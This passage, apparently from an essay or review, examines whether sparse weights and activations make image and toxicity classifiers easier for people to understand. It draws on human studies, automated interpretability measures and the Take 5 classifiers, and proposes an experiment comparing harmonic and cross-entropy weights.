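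The better evidence comes from the researchers' own inspection of two language models that label comments as toxic. For the first, they drew word clouds of the words that most activate each feature. In the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that indicate toxicity. In the clouds for the dense layer's ten largest features, these words made up 7.5%, so the model's bias in linking them to toxicity was easier to miss.

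The second model had been trained to avoid this bias, but its sparse layer instead used identity words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments. The sparse version called 74% of them non-toxic, and the original dense version 62%, so the sparse layer had revealed a real fault in the dense model. Here a few experts looked for bias and found it, which is closer to how researchers would use such a tool than the apartment experiments are.

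### Naming a feature

In another experiment, Wong and colleagues used a standard ImageNet network and chose 1,000 pairs of classes for each layer. Each pair shared a feature that had a substantial weight for both classes. Workers saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most, and had to say whether all six shared a pattern and describe it. Using two classes matters because six photographs from a single class, such as marimbas, would have much in common that is unrelated to the feature.

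Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Since both layers use the same features, the sparse one must rely more on features that people can recognise. The experiment doesn't show that the workers' descriptions were correct, though. A worker might write "red" for a feature that responds to round objects.

How researchers display a feature also affects whether people can name it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described 100 features from a sparse autoencoder and rated how clear each one was, using images generated by three different methods. Both the people and the AI models gave the best ratings to one method, EnergyDPS. The features and their weights were the same across methods, so a low score from human raters may be due to the images.

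### Units that are rarely active

Activations can be sparse too. A hidden unit that is active for only a few images might respond to something specific, which should make it easier to recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea as part of a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

The experiment covered 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that strongly activate it and nine that do the opposite, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks. Each unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give about 50%.

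The models all scored around 80% with real photographs as examples. None did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, though some others were far larger or had trained on 400 million images. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model the researchers made them for. Wong and colleagues used synthetic images in their prediction task, so their workers might have done better with photographs.

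The 80% score also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most extreme in the whole dataset. When the researchers used images from the 99th percentile of activation instead, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. The researchers tested only two models this way, but the drop suggests that people had learned to recognise a unit's extremes rather than its general behaviour.

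Zimmermann and colleagues measured sparseness in two ways, using ImageNet's validation images:

- the average share of positions in a unit's activation map (its outputs across the image) where the unit is inactive
- the share of images for which the unit is inactive everywhere

Neither measure had a strong relationship with the human scores. Noise could hide a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one. Each score is based on about 30 answers, so the measured score of a unit with a true score of 80% would vary by about 7 points either way by chance.

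This result doesn't apply to sparse weights, because how often a unit is active doesn't determine how many classes it has non-zero weights for. For example, a unit that is active for one photograph in a hundred can still have a non-zero weight for all 1,000 classes.

### Replacing people with a score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop an automatic substitute for human experiments.

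Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, propose an automated measure of how interpretable individual units are. They report that it correlates well with existing human measurements. According to *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a set of charts published with the work, it also ranks the models in the same order as people did. In the workshop version, they also report checking its predictions in a new experiment with people.

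This makes it a much better proxy than one that nobody has compared with human answers, but the skill it stands in for is narrow. It can rank models correctly while misjudging some units, because errors on single units can average out. The human scores it matches also come from the easy version of the task, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that units with high scores on that version didn't necessarily score high when the task was harder.

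*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a similar approach, with separate measures for how clear a unit's examples are, how similar two units are, and how far a unit mixes unrelated concepts. User studies show that the measures agree with human judgement and often outperform the participants. That helps with finding structure in a network, but it complicates using the measures in place of people, because a measure that detects patterns people miss could rate a unit as clear when no person would.

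The same paper reports that adding a sparsity loss during training improves interpretability overall. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes concepts clearer but also more redundant. The sparsity result is more encouraging than that of the 2023 experiment, but that experiment compared units in finished networks rather than training networks to be sparse.

### Five features per class

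If shorter explanations help, the obvious next step is to shorten them further. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) builds image classifiers that use an average of five features per class, chosen from a pool of 50.

They first train a network with cross-entropy and an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 features, fit a sparse final layer using Wong and colleagues' method, and retrain the earlier layers with the final layer fixed. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

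| Dataset | All 2,048 features | Five per class, from 2,048 | Five per class, from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-2011) | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Birds (NABirds) | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Aircraft | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Cars | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

The small loss of accuracy is impressive, but it depends on the retraining. Without it, the ImageNet model with 50 features reaches only 44.8% accuracy. Retraining also changes what the features respond to. With 1,000 classes, five features per class and 50 features in total, the average feature has a nonzero weight for 100 classes. It seems unlikely that many such features stand for something a person could name. Past some point, making the weights sparser may make the features harder to understand.

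Norrenbrock and colleagues claim that their models are easier to interpret, but their main text reports no experiment in which people try to use one. One of their two reasons for the claim is the psychologist George Miller's 1956 result that people can handle seven things at once, plus or minus two. This may be a reason to keep a list short, but a short list doesn't help if nobody can tell what the items on it are.

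Their other reason is that some features match attributes that people had already labelled in the bird photographs, such as a needle-shaped bill. To score a match, they take the feature's average activation on photographs with the attribute, subtract its average on those without it, and divide by the feature's full range. If a feature runs from 0 to 10 and averages 6 for birds with a needle-shaped bill and 2 for other birds, it scores 0.4. In the model they show, some features correspond to colours or shapes and others to no labelled attribute. This is evidence that some features can be named, although the people who labelled the photographs never saw the features.

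### What each kind of sparsity has helped with

The experiments measured sparsity in different ways, and the table shows how each measure related to the three abilities. A dash means the experiment didn't make that comparison.

| What was sparse | Predicting an output | Catching an error | Naming a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer weights (Wong and colleagues) | helped | – | helped |
| Visible weights of a price model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | helped | no strong effect | – |
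| Activations of a unit (Zimmermann and colleagues) | no strong relationship, for the unit's own output | – | – |

In both experiments where sparser weights helped people predict a model's outputs, sparsity was measured by counting the weights that are exactly zero. None of these experiments used Hoyer's measure, the Gini index or the participation ratio, so it is still an assumption that a better score on one of those would help anyone. The same is true of a count of weights below some threshold, like the one Baek and colleagues used with their digit pictures.

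These experiments also don't show whether people understand models trained with harmonic loss better than models trained with cross-entropy, because the final layers that Wong and colleagues compared differ only in their penalty. Baek and colleagues support their claims with pictures, explained variance and parallelograms, none of which requires a person to use the model.

Prototypes in general call for some caution. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, by Kim and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues, that point to a gap between what people find similar and what prototype-based image models score as similar. Those models compare an image with learned prototypes and pass the similarities to a simple classifier, so they differ from a harmonic layer. But a harmonic layer also relies on distance, so a prototype that looks like a three helps a reader only if the inputs the model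 places close to it also look like threes to the reader.

The one-layer digit model would be an easy place to test this, but it is right about 92.5% of the time, so people who ignore the weights and just read the digit will predict its answer almost that often. Explanation utility could then be at most about 7.5 points. It would be better to use only the roughly 750 test images that each model gets wrong, tell participants that the model made a mistake, and ask which of the other nine digits it chose.

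One group would see the harmonic weights and another the cross-entropy weights. A third should see plain class means labeled as the harmonic model's weights. If the third group predicted the harmonic model's mistakes as well as the first, the harmonic weights would be helping people only because they look like digits, not because they show how this model differs from a simple average.
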